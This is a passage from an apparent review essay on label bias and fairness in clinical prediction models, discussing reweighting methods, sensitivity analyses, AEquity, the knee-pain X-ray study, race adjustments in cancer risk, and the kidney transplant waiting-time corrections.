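Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, weight training examples to correct for wrong labels. They assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness criterion, and that whoever assigned the recorded labels was biased but tried to be accurate, making the recorded labels as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

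Under this assumption, training on the recorded labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of patients. To find the weights, the developer trains a model and measures the remaining unfairness. If the model flags too few people in a group, the developer gives more weight to that group's recorded cases and less to its other members, then trains again.

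In the example with missed diagnoses, weighting each recorded case in group B 2.7 times as heavily as a patient without a diagnosis would make the disease appear equally common in both groups. Blum and Stangl prove that this weighting recovers the best model when random mislabelling is the only fault. The estimated risk for group B's high-risk patients rises from 40% to 64%, so the model correctly flags them at a 50% threshold, but it still underestimates their true risk of 80%.

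Weighting to equalise prevalence can fail when two errors in the data cancel out. Suppose group B has 200 ill and 600 healthy patients, but the data omit 400 healthy patients and record 100 ill ones as healthy. The recorded prevalence is then 100 in 400, or 25%, the same as the true prevalence. If prevalence in group A is also 25%, a developer comparing the two groups would see nothing to correct, although half of group B's diagnoses are missing.

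Jiang and Nachum tested their method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", then required the models to predict "2" for about 10% of images.

| Training method | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| True labels | 97.85% |
| Altered labels, no constraint | 88.18% |
| Altered labels, adjustment after training | 89.79% |
| Altered labels, constraint during training | 94.05% |
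| Altered labels, reweighting | 96.16% |

Reweighting removed most of the damage, and even the ordinary constraint removed more than half. But the researchers had supplied a crucial figure, the true share of 2s (10%). A hospital that suspects missed diagnoses does not know the equivalent figure, the true rate of disease in each group.

### Experiments that add known errors

The best way to test a constraint is to add errors to correct data, train on the result and measure performance against the correct outcomes. Wick and colleagues did this in 2019, using synthetic data in which both groups had the same rate of positive outcomes. When labels were wrong, a penalty for demographic parity made models both fairer and more accurate. When people were selectively missing from the data, the same penalty overcorrected. A version that measured the gap on an unbiased sample without outcomes avoided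 this problem, which supports Kallus and Zhou's view of what extra data can achieve.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) explains these results mathematically. Wrong labels don't change the mix of people in the data, so a model's gap between groups in the share of people flagged is the same in the biased data as in the fair population. Selection does change the mix, so even the right model can show a gap in the biased data, and removing that gap moves the model away from the right one.

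Experiments by Favier and colleagues partly confirm their theory. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model cannot predict people's group from its output, performed best with wrong labels but did poorly under selection bias. Reweighing should have suited selection bias in theory, but performed less well than expected. Favier and colleagues could not fully explain why, though they suspect that weights have little effect on the type of model they used.

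Recent experiments also show that whether fairness constraints work depends heavily on the type of error. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests models that outline objects in images, trained on data with parts of the outlines systematically removed. On images of faces, fairness penalties and adversarial training did little or nothing to reduce the true performance gap. These errors follow a visible pattern that a model can learn, unlike the random errors in Blum and Stangl's theorem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that no method it tested completely removed historical bias from synthetic data. In *FairSelect* (2026), individual methods reduced unfairness in synthetic data designed to match their assumptions, but the study cautions against expecting any method to work reliably elsewhere.

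### How often health records meet the assumptions

Blum and Stangl assume that groups have equal rates of the outcome, but acknowledge that this may not be true. They defend the assumption with the example of crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at different rates. Some diseases may fit this pattern, but the rates of many diseases vary with age, sex or living conditions. When the groups' rates differ, the theorem no longer guarantees the best model, although the recorded true positive rate can still be correct.

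The independence assumption is harder to defend. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, in their study of chronic kidney disease, model the chance of a diagnostic test as depending on disease stage and other patient characteristics, some of which may also affect risk. Patients with advanced disease are more likely to have a diagnosis and probably get higher scores. A model will then identify a larger share of the diagnosed patients than of those whose disease was missed. *Bias in medical AI* adds that a recorded diagnosis often reflects one clinician's subjective decision.

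The constraint can still help when the violation is moderate. Suppose a model catches 80% of diagnosed patients and 60% of missed ones in both groups, and doctors miss 10% of ill patients in group A and 40% in group B. The model's recorded detection rate is 80% in both groups, but its actual rates are 78% in group A and 72% in group B. This 6-point gap may be much smaller than the one the developers started with. If the model caught only 20% of missed patients, the actual rates would be 74% and 56%, a gap of 18 points.

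Independence is most plausible when clerical accidents cause the errors, as when a laboratory system fails to transmit some results or staff enter the wrong code. It is least plausible for people who rarely see a doctor.

Kallus and Zhou's assumption about testing fits a screening programme that invites people by recorded age and sex, provided that those who accept differ from those who decline only in ways the records capture. It fits emergency care poorly, given Mullainathan and Obermeyer's evidence that doctors there use unrecorded information. Hospitals often have the extra data the method needs because they hold records on patients they chose not to test, but they have no such data on people who never came to the hospital.

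Data can occasionally rule out an assumption about labelling errors. Favier and colleagues imagine records in which 71% of men and 27% of women have a positive label. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have a positive label, so if women lost positive labels purely at random, they lost at most a third of them, and their true rate is at most 41%. Nearly all men with doctorates have a positive label and nearly none with only a bachelor's degree do. Random errors would have blurred that pattern, so the true rate among men must be about 71%. Random mislabelling therefore cannot explain these records if the true rates were equal. But when the data are consistent with an assumption, they usually fit many different amounts of error, each implying different thresholds, and only outside information can show which amount is right.

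## How to detect unfairness that performance tests miss

Errors in recorded outcomes usually cannot be detected from the records alone, and performance tests can even look better as the records get worse. In the experiments on incomplete outlines of faces in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, researchers raised the level of distortion in one group's outlines from 50% to 75%. The performance gap between groups grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the correct outlines, but shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the altered ones.

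The same paper tests an audit that needs only the altered outlines. It estimates how many look wrong, whether they are concentrated in one group, and the direction of the errors. An audit like this can find labels that don't fit the rest. But if doctors overlook a disease in the same kind of patient every time, no single record looks wrong, and finding the error requires evidence beyond the recorded outcomes.

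### Evidence from outside the recorded outcomes

A second measure of illness can show that the same score means different things in different groups. The evaluator compares the groups on the second measure at each score level, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions and laboratory results. This works only if errors in the two measures have different causes. A blood test can reveal a missed diagnosis in someone who saw a doctor, but not in a patient who never reached a clinic and so was never tested.

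A hospital can also test a random sample of patients more carefully. In the earlier example of missed diagnoses, the model flagged 108 of group B's 120 diagnosed patients (90%) but only 20 of the 80 whom doctors had missed. Suppose the hospital tests a random quarter of the 880 patients without a diagnosis. On average, it will find 20 who are ill, 5 of whom the model had flagged. Multiplying by four gives an estimated 80 missed patients, 20 of them flagged. Adding the diagnosed patients gives an estimated true positive rate of 128 in 200, or 64%.

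With 20 cases, the model's detection rate among missed patients could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Even if the hospital knew exactly how many patients doctors had missed, the overall rate could therefore lie between about 58% and 74%, which is imprecise but rules out 90%. The sample has to be random because doctors' choices about whom to test distorted the records.

The share of tests that are positive can help show whether doctors apply the same standard for testing each group. In the earlier censoring example, doctors tested 155 of group B's 405 patients and found 50 cases, so 32% of tests were positive. If group A has the same mix of patients and doctors test all of them, they will find 100 cases in 405, or 25%. The higher rate in group B suggests that its patients needed stronger signs of illness to get a test. However, a group at higher risk will have a higher share of positive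 tests even under the same standard, so the evaluator should compare patients at similar risk. This is difficult when doctors act on unrecorded information.

### How much error would overturn a finding

If no better measure exists, an evaluator can still ask how wrong the records would have to be to change the conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed a sensitivity analysis for this purpose. Let p be the share of a group's patients who have a recorded illness and whom the model flags, q the share who have a recorded illness and whom it does not flag, and α the share who are ill but count as healthy. If every recorded case is real,

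p / (p + q + α) ≤ actual true positive rate ≤ (p + α) / (p + q + α).

This generalizes the earlier calculation, which gave a range of 54% to 94%, depending on whether the model flagged none or all of the missed patients. Fogliato and colleagues derive similar limits for the false positive rate, the positive predictive value and the AUC.

In the example, the recorded true positive rate was 90% in both groups. Group B has 1,000 patients, so p is 0.108 and q is 0.012. Suppose group A's records are correct and the model flagged none of the group B patients whom doctors missed. An α of 0.015, or 15 missed patients in 1,000, would then lower group B's true positive rate to 0.108/0.135, or 80%, and overturn the finding of equal performance with a gap of 10 points. If the model flagged a quarter of the missed patients, it would take about 22 to produce the same gap. People who know the local clinics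 can then judge whether doctors might have missed that many.

Fogliato and colleagues applied their method to criminal justice, where arrests are used as a proxy for crimes. The COMPAS score had an AUC of about 0.69 for both Black and White defendants. If a further 5% of White defendants had reoffended without being arrested, the AUC for White defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. At 12%, the range would be 0.51 to 0.84. The score also passed a statistical test of equal calibration, but it could have failed if 20 White defendants had reoffended without being arrested.

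The analysis can also cast doubt on an apparent bias. A score the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate White offenders' risk. But the score could have been equally calibrated if 6.9% of the White offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest.

These results describe the most favourable or unfavourable pattern of errors. For example, the 20 undetected reoffenders would all need to have the same score. If their scores were spread more evenly, it would take 30. A fragile finding does not prove that any errors exist. The limits are wide because the method makes no assumption about which cases go unrecorded.

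Outside knowledge can narrow the possible explanations for a difference between groups, sometimes by showing the likely direction of errors in the data. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, use diabetes as an example. Black and Asian patients in the United States have a higher recorded risk of diabetes than White patients. Since underdiagnosis tends to affect disadvantaged groups, complete records would probably show an even larger difference. Label bias is therefore unlikely to explain the recorded difference.

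### How AEquity works

Gulamali and colleagues designed AEquity to flag biased data early, using a small sample. It measures how many patients a model needs to learn the characteristics of people with a given outcome, and compares that number across groups.

1. The developer draws a small sample with equal numbers from each group. Gulamali and colleagues used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.
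2. For each outcome and group, the developer trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. With X-rays, the input is the set of numbers that an existing image model produces from each picture.
3. The developer repeats the training with different numbers of patients and fits a curve to the reconstruction error. The curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends, serves to estimate the sample size needed for learning.
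4. The base-2 logarithm of that sample size is the AEq value. A value one unit higher means that the model needs twice as many patients.
5. The developer calculates another AEq value for the two groups combined.

If several outcomes are available, the developer chooses the one with the smallest difference in AEq between the groups. The developer then uses the combined AEq value to decide what further data to collect. If it is lower than both groups' own values, the developer infers under-representation and collects balanced data. If it is higher, the developer infers that presentation is more varied in one group and collects data mainly from the group with the higher AEq.

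Gulamali and colleagues first tried AEquity on the data from the cost-prediction study. Among high-risk patients, the AEq values for Black and White patients differed by 0.47 when the outcome was total cost, so one group needed about 39% more patients than the other. When the outcome was active chronic conditions, the difference was 0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16), or about 4%. The AEquity results therefore supported using chronic conditions, which researchers already knew to be the better outcome. Among low-risk patients, the groups differed significantly on every outcome, but less on chronic conditions than on either measure of cost.

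### Results on chest X-rays

Gulamali and colleagues also used AEquity to decide whose X-rays to add to a training set of 30,000. With ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the difference in AUC between Black and White patients shrank by 29% to 96.5% across all nine findings. The journal version, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, adds results for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that performed better overall.

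| Model and finding | AUC for White patients, before and after | AUC for Black patients, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.64, 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, enlarged heart | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.75, 0.76 |
| ResNet-50, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.65, 0.61 |
| Vision transformer, pneumonia | 0.778, 0.778 | 0.771, 0.784 |
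| Vision transformer, atelectasis | 0.851, 0.843 | 0.846, 0.840 |
| Vision transformer, pneumothorax | 0.818, 0.808 | 0.744, 0.737 |

The atelectasis result with ResNet-50 is a real improvement because results improved for Black patients without worsening for White patients. The headline figure of 96.5% is less impressive because it refers to enlarged heart, where the initial gap was only about 0.01. Neither group benefited for consolidation, since the gap narrowed but the AUC fell by about 0.04 in both groups.

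The changes were much smaller with the vision transformer. For four of the nine findings, AEquity led the researchers to keep the ordinary mix of patients, so nothing changed. The largest AUC gain was 0.013, for pneumonia in Black patients, and AUC fell slightly in both groups for atelectasis and pneumothorax. The atelectasis gap was 0.05 with ResNet-50 but only 0.005 with the vision transformer before AEquity changed the data, so switching models narrowed that gap as much as choosing patients differently did. For pneumothorax, however, the gap was larger with the vision transformer.

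The researchers also seem to have departed from their own rule, which is to collect more data from the group with the higher AEq value. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the value was 8.78 for Black patients, 9.12 for White patients and 9.48 for both combined, but the researchers collected more data from Black patients. They did the same when predicting deaths in a national health survey, where the values were 6.6 for Black participants and 7.0 for White participants. Elsewhere they describe the rule as favouring the "protected population". The gap narrowed in both cases, but this is not good evidence that AEq values identify the right group.

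### Whether learning difficulty is evidence of unfairness

The argument for AEquity is that a distorted outcome can select different kinds of patients in each group. If Black patients have to be sicker than White patients before their care becomes expensive, the high-cost patients in the two groups will differ, and one group may be harder for a model to learn. The cost data fit this explanation, but they are an easy test because there were only three outcomes to choose from and the answer was already known.

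AEq can differ between groups even when every label is right, because the same disease may vary more in one group or one group's images may be less clear. In the health survey, the AEq values for Black and White participants differed by 1.00 for death within one year and by 0.60 for death within five years, so the researchers preferred the five-year outcome. But deaths within one year are recorded no less accurately than deaths within five. The appropriate outcome depends on the decision, and a doctor who needs to know a patient's risk for the coming year cannot use the five-year risk instead just because the groups' AEq values are closer for that outcome.

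Equal AEq values do not prove fairness either. Suppose doctors miss 40% of group B's ill patients at random. The patients they do diagnose are then a random sample of the ill, and an autoencoder will learn them just as easily as if doctors had missed nobody. The AEq values for diagnosed patients could be the same in both groups, even though the records omit 40% of group B's cases.

Choosing the outcome with the smallest difference can also go wrong. If two groups have similar records overall, selecting patients by the last digit of their file number would give nearly equal AEq values but would not help find those who need care. A small difference is therefore useful only for choosing among outcomes that already make clinical sense.

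Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot identify the cause of a difference unless the data include it. A higher AEquity value might lead researchers to suspect poor access to care, but they would need data on access to confirm it. The team also did not test for label bias in the X-rays, because they had no better labels to compare with. AEquity is best used as a quick way to decide which outcomes and groups to investigate first.

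### Comparing what each input contributes

Parsons, Girwar and colleagues (2026), in *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, look for signs of unfairness in the model's inputs. They used the 2016 records of 112,872 patients of Dutch general practices, 16% of whom had a non-Western migration background, to predict who would go into hospital the following year. They first compared the groups' characteristics and the way their diagnoses clustered, and examined whether social and economic differences explained the outcome. They then compared the model's performance in each group, the inputs that drove its predictions, and those that drove its errors.

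Ordinary performance measures differed little between Dutch and non-Western patients. The main model missed 33.3% of hospital stays in the Dutch group and 34.9% in the non-Western group, and was slightly more accurate for the latter. A model based on prescriptions instead of diagnoses had more equal error rates. This comparison makes modest use of a second measure, but it changes only the inputs and keeps the same recorded outcome.

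The inputs differed more. Doctors had recorded cancer in 5.6% of Dutch patients and 2.6% of non-Western patients. When the researchers trained a separate model for each group, a cancer diagnosis raised the predicted risk of a hospital stay more for non-Western patients. Parsons and colleagues suggest that these patients may take part in screening less often, so doctors find their cancers later. If so, their lower rate of recorded cancer could partly reflect missed disease, which comparing error rates would not reveal.

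This hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. If it were true, a model trained on both groups together should have underestimated the risk for non-Western patients with cancer, and cancer should have contributed more to the missed hospital stays in that group. It contributed less, perhaps partly because fewer patients in that group had the diagnosis. The diagnosis groups in the data do not show how advanced a cancer was, and a missing code can mean either that the patient was healthy or that nobody recorded the disease. The model also performed poorly, since only about 18% of the patients it flagged went into hospital. The method can help identify which records to check, but those records still need checking.

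### What current guidance asks for

GUIDE comes closest to recommending both kinds of test. A panel of 14 experts agreed on its 31 items, which concern the use of race in clinical prediction models. It recommends that developers report performance for each racial or ethnic group, preferably using AUC and calibration instead of threshold-dependent measures. A separate item recommends examining whether the outcome is "similarly informative" across groups and suits the decision. Ladin and colleagues explain that the usual performance measures will not expose label bias, and that adding race to a model can worsen the bias by helping the model predict a false difference. But GUIDE does not specify a test for label bias or how much evidence is enough.

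Other guidance gives some attention to the data as well as to performance. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for prediction models, researchers should give results for key groups and state whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across social groups. PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge the quality of such studies, including how researchers defined and measured the outcome. STANDING Together recommends that people who compile health data sets document the data's limitations and known biases. However, disclosure does not guarantee detection, since a study can describe its diagnosis codes fully without anyone knowing how many cases the codes leave out.

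*Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, a preprint by Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), partly explains why the guidance is so general. Matos and colleagues observe that TRIPOD+AI and STANDING Together treat fairness metrics cautiously and include little about specific ones, and they attribute this to limited understanding of the metrics. Only 18 of the 62 metrics in the preprint were originally for healthcare, and only one measures clinical usefulness. Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUCs, advise caution with summary measures of calibration, and advise against equalised odds because it combines two kinds of error in one figure. They prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group to equality regardless of the consequences.

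The advice to choose a metric based on whether the recorded outcomes can be trusted helps only developers who already suspect a problem with those outcomes, and no metric in the collection can be used to check for one.

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule (§ 92.210) extends the ban to discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule does not require them to test a tool's performance or check the outcome it predicts. A tool that uses none of these inputs can still have label bias. The general ban applies to such a tool, but organisations have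 no duty under the rule to look for it.

Organisations had to comply by May 2025. Shortly before the deadline, the American College of Radiology reported that changing priorities, a reorganisation of the health department and the removal of online guidance had made future enforcement less clear. In October 2025, a court struck down parts of the rule, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list § 92.210 among the affected provisions and states that the rest of the rule remains in force.

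A final rule that HHS issued in 2026 may matter more for label bias. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that the rule drops disparate impact as a basis for finding discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Under disparate impact, a neutral practice can count as discrimination because of its effects, whatever anyone intended. Developers who choose a poor proxy such as cost rarely intend to disadvantage anyone, so a claim based on effects is the most natural legal challenge to label bias. Title VI is a separate law, but Section 1557 relies on it for its ban on racial discrimination, so the rule's effect on § 92.210 is uncertain.

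## Why the two problems call for different remedies

A hospital that suspects its model is unfair has to decide what to change: the training data, the outcome the model predicts, or something outside the model altogether. The argument for treating predictive bias and residual unfairness separately has four premises:

1. The two problems need different evidence. Recorded outcomes can reveal predictive bias, but finding residual unfairness usually takes information from outside them.
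2. They respond to different interventions. More data, better inputs or a fairness constraint can reduce predictive bias. Residual unfairness usually calls for a better outcome to predict, outcomes for patients who are missing from the data, or a change in care.
3. Different people have to act. Developers can do most of the work on predictive bias, while much of the work on residual unfairness falls to hospitals and policymakers.
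4. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse.

The conclusion depends most on premise 4. If it were false, developers could apply every remedy at once without finding out which problem they had. The other premises have exceptions; for example, an equal opportunity constraint can correct for diagnoses that doctors miss at random.

### Knee pain: a better outcome to predict

Black patients in the United States report more pain from osteoarthritis of the knee than White patients. Radiologists grade the disease on X-rays from 0 to 4, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. In earlier studies, the racial gap in pain was nearly as large among patients with the same grade. This seemed to mean that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for instance from stress or social isolation.

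In 2021, American researchers tested whether the grades were missing something inside the knee. They built a neural network to predict from X-rays how much pain patients reported, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents their work as an example of machine learning designed to remedy a disparity. They trained the network on data from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others, 16% of whom were Black.

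| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share of gap explained by radiologists' grades | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The network explained nearly five times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, so a good part of the extra pain seems to have causes visible on an X-ray.

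An ordinary performance test would have favoured the wrong model. A network of the same design as the pain network, trained to predict the radiologists' grades, explained 87% of the variation in them. The pain network explained only 16% of the variation in the pain patients reported, but the grades explained even less, at 10%. The evidence against the grades came from these patient reports. A developer who compared how well each network predicted its own label would have chosen the one that reproduced the grades, along with whatever the grades miss.

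The team then retrained the pain network without any Black patients. It explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. Networks trained on sets of the same size that included Black patients explained 4.9 times as much on average. The new label therefore helped even without Black patients in the training data, and including them roughly doubled the benefit. If the label had still been the radiologists' grade, adding Black patients could only have made the network better at predicting that grade.

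A network can also predict pain using shortcuts, such as signs of which clinic took the X-ray. Dartmouth Health reports that networks trained on the same collection of X-rays could "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Another network identified the clinic with more than 95% accuracy, and patients differed between clinics. The pain researchers had partly anticipated this. When they trained on four clinics and tested on the fifth, the network still explained an average of 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grades. It also predicted pain almost as strongly after they adjusted for race, income and education. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends mainly on shortcuts, but nobody knows which features of the knee the network uses.

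The researchers also simulated a rule that offers surgery to patients with both severe pain and severe disease. When they replaced the grades with the network's score, while rating the same number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They did not test whether surgery would help these additional patients.

### Family history: a better use of poor inputs

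*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines a model with a weak input, reported family history of colorectal cancer. The model used data on 77,836 Black and White adults in the southeastern United States to predict who would develop the disease within ten years. Black participants had slightly more cancer (1.5% against 1.3%), but fewer of them reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%), and more said they did not know their family history. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants and made no difference among Black participants.

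A model that omitted race and gave family history the same weight for everyone underestimated cancer risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. When the researchers added race and let the weight of family history differ by race, calibration improved in both groups. The share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. AUC among Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611, so checking ranking alone would have missed most of the change. Comparing predicted risk with recorded cancers was enough to reveal the miscalibration.

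Unreported family histories probably do not explain the whole difference. If the figure for White participants is right, nearly half of the Black participants without a reported family history would need to have one for missing reports alone to lower the effect to 29%, the top of the confidence interval for Black participants. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting may contribute. For prediction, the cause of the difference matters less than whether cancers are recorded correctly.

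### How the same remedy can backfire

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a family history of a cancer. Those 200 have a 4% risk of the cancer and everyone else has a 1% risk, so 16 people in each group will develop it. The records show all 200 family histories in group A but only 100 in group B. The table describes the people with no family history on record.

| No family history on record | Group A | Group B |
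|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 900 |
| Actual cancers | 8 | 12 |
| Actual risk | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| **If the records show every cancer** | | |
| Estimated risk, group not an input | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Estimated risk, group an input | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| **If doctors miss half of these cancers in group B** | | |
| Estimated risk, group not an input | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Estimated risk, group an input | 1.0% | 0.7% |

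If every cancer is recorded, adding group membership corrects both estimates. But doctors may rely on the same incomplete family histories when deciding whom to screen, and so miss cancers in group B. Adding group membership then lowers group B's estimate to half its actual risk, below the estimate for group A. The model would still be perfectly calibrated against the records.

Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may not help if the label is biased. Their results held under other definitions of the cancer outcome, which eases concern about errors in any one source. However, no definition can include undiagnosed cancers.

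A remedy for unequal error rates can also disadvantage a group that unjust conditions have harmed. Coots and colleagues calculated that equalising the share of lung cancers that screening misses would raise the screening threshold for Black patients.

Heart disease scores have needed changes to both outcomes and inputs. Coots and colleagues write that the Framingham score predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well in Black patients but did not cover heart failure, which was more common among them. Researchers later widened the outcome to include heart failure and stroke. Another score, the pooled cohort equations, added race as an input and predicted first cardiovascular events in Black patients better than other scores did. Adding race to the original score could have made it more accurate for coronary heart disease, but it still would not have covered heart failure.

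### Kidney transplants: a correction outside the model

Doctors estimate kidney function from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the race adjustment in the older equations raised Black patients' estimates by 21% in one version and 16% in another. This affected transplants because patients who are not on dialysis begin to accumulate waiting time only when their estimate falls to 20 or below. The 16% adjustment would raise a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9, so the patient would accumulate no time.

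The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplant waiting lists, banned race-based equations in July 2022 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). A new equation could let future patients start accruing waiting time sooner, but it could not return the time that people already on the list had lost, so OPTN introduced a second policy in January 2023 to restore it. According to OPTN's *FAQs about eGFR waiting time modifications*, every kidney transplant programme had a year to find the Black candidates whom the old equations had affected, apply for corrections and notify all its candidates.

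HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) summarises a national study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, which compared transplant rates before and after the policy among 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. Transplants for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, with no significant change for other candidates. Rates then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 listings per month in both groups, which suggests that something other than the policy caused the decline.

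This is good evidence that the correction worked, because a general increase in transplants would have appeared in both groups. HCPLive's *Rewriting Race-Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access* adds that transplants from living donors did not change significantly among Black candidates. This fits the explanation, since a patient whose relative donates a kidney does not depend on the waiting list. The study found no significant loss for other candidates, but donated kidneys are scarce, so giving some people more priority probably made some others wait longer.

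Hospitals had to do most of this work, rather than the developers of the equation. Obayemi and colleagues report that at a large Chicago transplant centre, only 109 of 274 potentially eligible Black candidates (40%) received extra time. Another 104 lacked the old laboratory results needed to prove they were eligible, and most of the rest had already received a transplant, left the list or died. Two other hospitals reported corrections for 26% and 54% of such patients. CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year. In June 2025, an OPTN committee proposed requiring programmes to have written protocols for the task (OPTN, 2025), which might reduce the variation between hospitals but cannot recover test results that no longer exist or replace tests that were never ordered.

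The case fits neither category entirely. If the old equations overestimated kidney function, they had predictive bias, which researchers could test for by measuring kidney function directly. The lost waiting time was a separate injustice that remained after the equation changed. If the old estimates were largely accurate, as Coots and colleagues argue, the policy did not correct a measurement error. The increase in transplants does not settle whether the old estimates were accurate.

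### Is label bias just predictive bias against the right outcome?

The gap on the record and the gap on the target, defined in the first section, differ only in the outcome they use. A critic could therefore say that label bias is predictive bias measured against the right outcome and needs no separate category.

The guidance by Ladin and colleagues partly supports this objection, because it treats label bias as a kind of algorithmic bias and uses "fairness" only for how decisions distribute care. But it also defines algorithmic bias as a difference between predicted risk and observed outcome rates, and a model that accurately predicts a wrong label shows no such difference.

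The objection is right mathematically and sometimes in practice. Once the knee researchers had patients' own reports of pain, they could measure what the grades had missed and reduce it with more representative training data. A hospital that carefully tests a random sample of patients can do the same for missed diagnoses. Residual unfairness can become ordinary predictive bias when someone obtains a better measure. Until then, developers can neither calculate the gap nor train a model to reduce it, so they need to look for new evidence before they choose a method.

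The objection does not apply when the model already predicts the right outcome and the injustice lies in the causes of that outcome. If unequal exposure to carcinogens gives one group more lung cancer, measuring cancer more accurately will not remove the inequality.

### Can one fault produce both problems?

Poor access to care can distort both inputs and recorded outcomes, as it does for patients who rarely see a doctor. In the family history example, the same missing information led the model to underestimate risk and doctors to miss cancers.

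The same fault in the data can contribute to both problems, so a single change in how the data are collected can help with both. If staff asked everyone in group B about their family history, the model would have better inputs and doctors would know whom to screen, so later records would contain more of the group's cancers.

Better inputs alone would not fix a model trained on incomplete records of past outcomes. Suppose staff complete group B's family histories, but the old records still omit half of the cancers among people whose files had shown no family history, whether or not they really had one. A model that includes group membership would estimate group B's risk at 3% with a family history and 0.5% without one, when the actual risks are 4% and 1%. The developers would need to correct the inputs and the outcome labels separately, even though both errors began with the same missing information.

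With AEquity, Gulamali and colleagues choose the outcome before deciding whose data to collect. That order is sensible for this work too, because collecting data first risks spending money on more examples of a label they later discard.

### Does "structural" become an excuse?

The term "residual unfairness" suggests something left over after developers have done what they can. Developers who attribute a gap to society may stop looking for mistakes they could fix.

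A flawed label can make a gap look structural, as the knee research shows. Earlier researchers had adjusted for the standard grades, found that most of the racial gap in pain remained, and concluded that its causes lay outside the knee. Changing the label raised the share of the gap that X-rays could explain from 9% to 43%, so another third of the gap was probably visible on images doctors already had. The remaining 57% is not necessarily structural, since some physical causes of pain may not appear on an X-ray. The developer of the cost-prediction score also removed most of its measured bias by changing the outcome it predicted, without adding new inputs.

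Given these cases, developers should have to show, before they call a remaining gap structural, that they compared other plausible outcomes, looked for patients missing from the data, and checked whether important inputs were less reliable in one group. The objection is a valid criticism of how people may use the term, but it is not a reason to treat the two problems as one, because a developer with only one category could point to equal performance on the recorded outcome and make none of these checks.

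These objections leave a narrower distinction than the four premises suggest. It separates gaps that the available outcomes can reveal from gaps that they cannot, and the boundary changes whenever someone finds a better measure. It does not divide faults into two kinds or assign each fault to one responsible party. The premise least weakened by these objections is that one remedy can worsen the other problem, because this remains true even when both problems have the same cause.

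Developers will still be unable to remove some unfairness. In a national registry study, *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise*, 58.1% of Black candidates received a kidney transplant within five years, compared with 75.9% of White candidates. Restoring lost waiting time addresses only the part of this gap that the old equations caused, and it does not help patients who never join the list. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* calls for further help for patients who face barriers to early kidney care and transplant evaluation. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, says that some patients whom a corrected estimate makes eligible may still not receive a transplant because of money or other social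 conditions.
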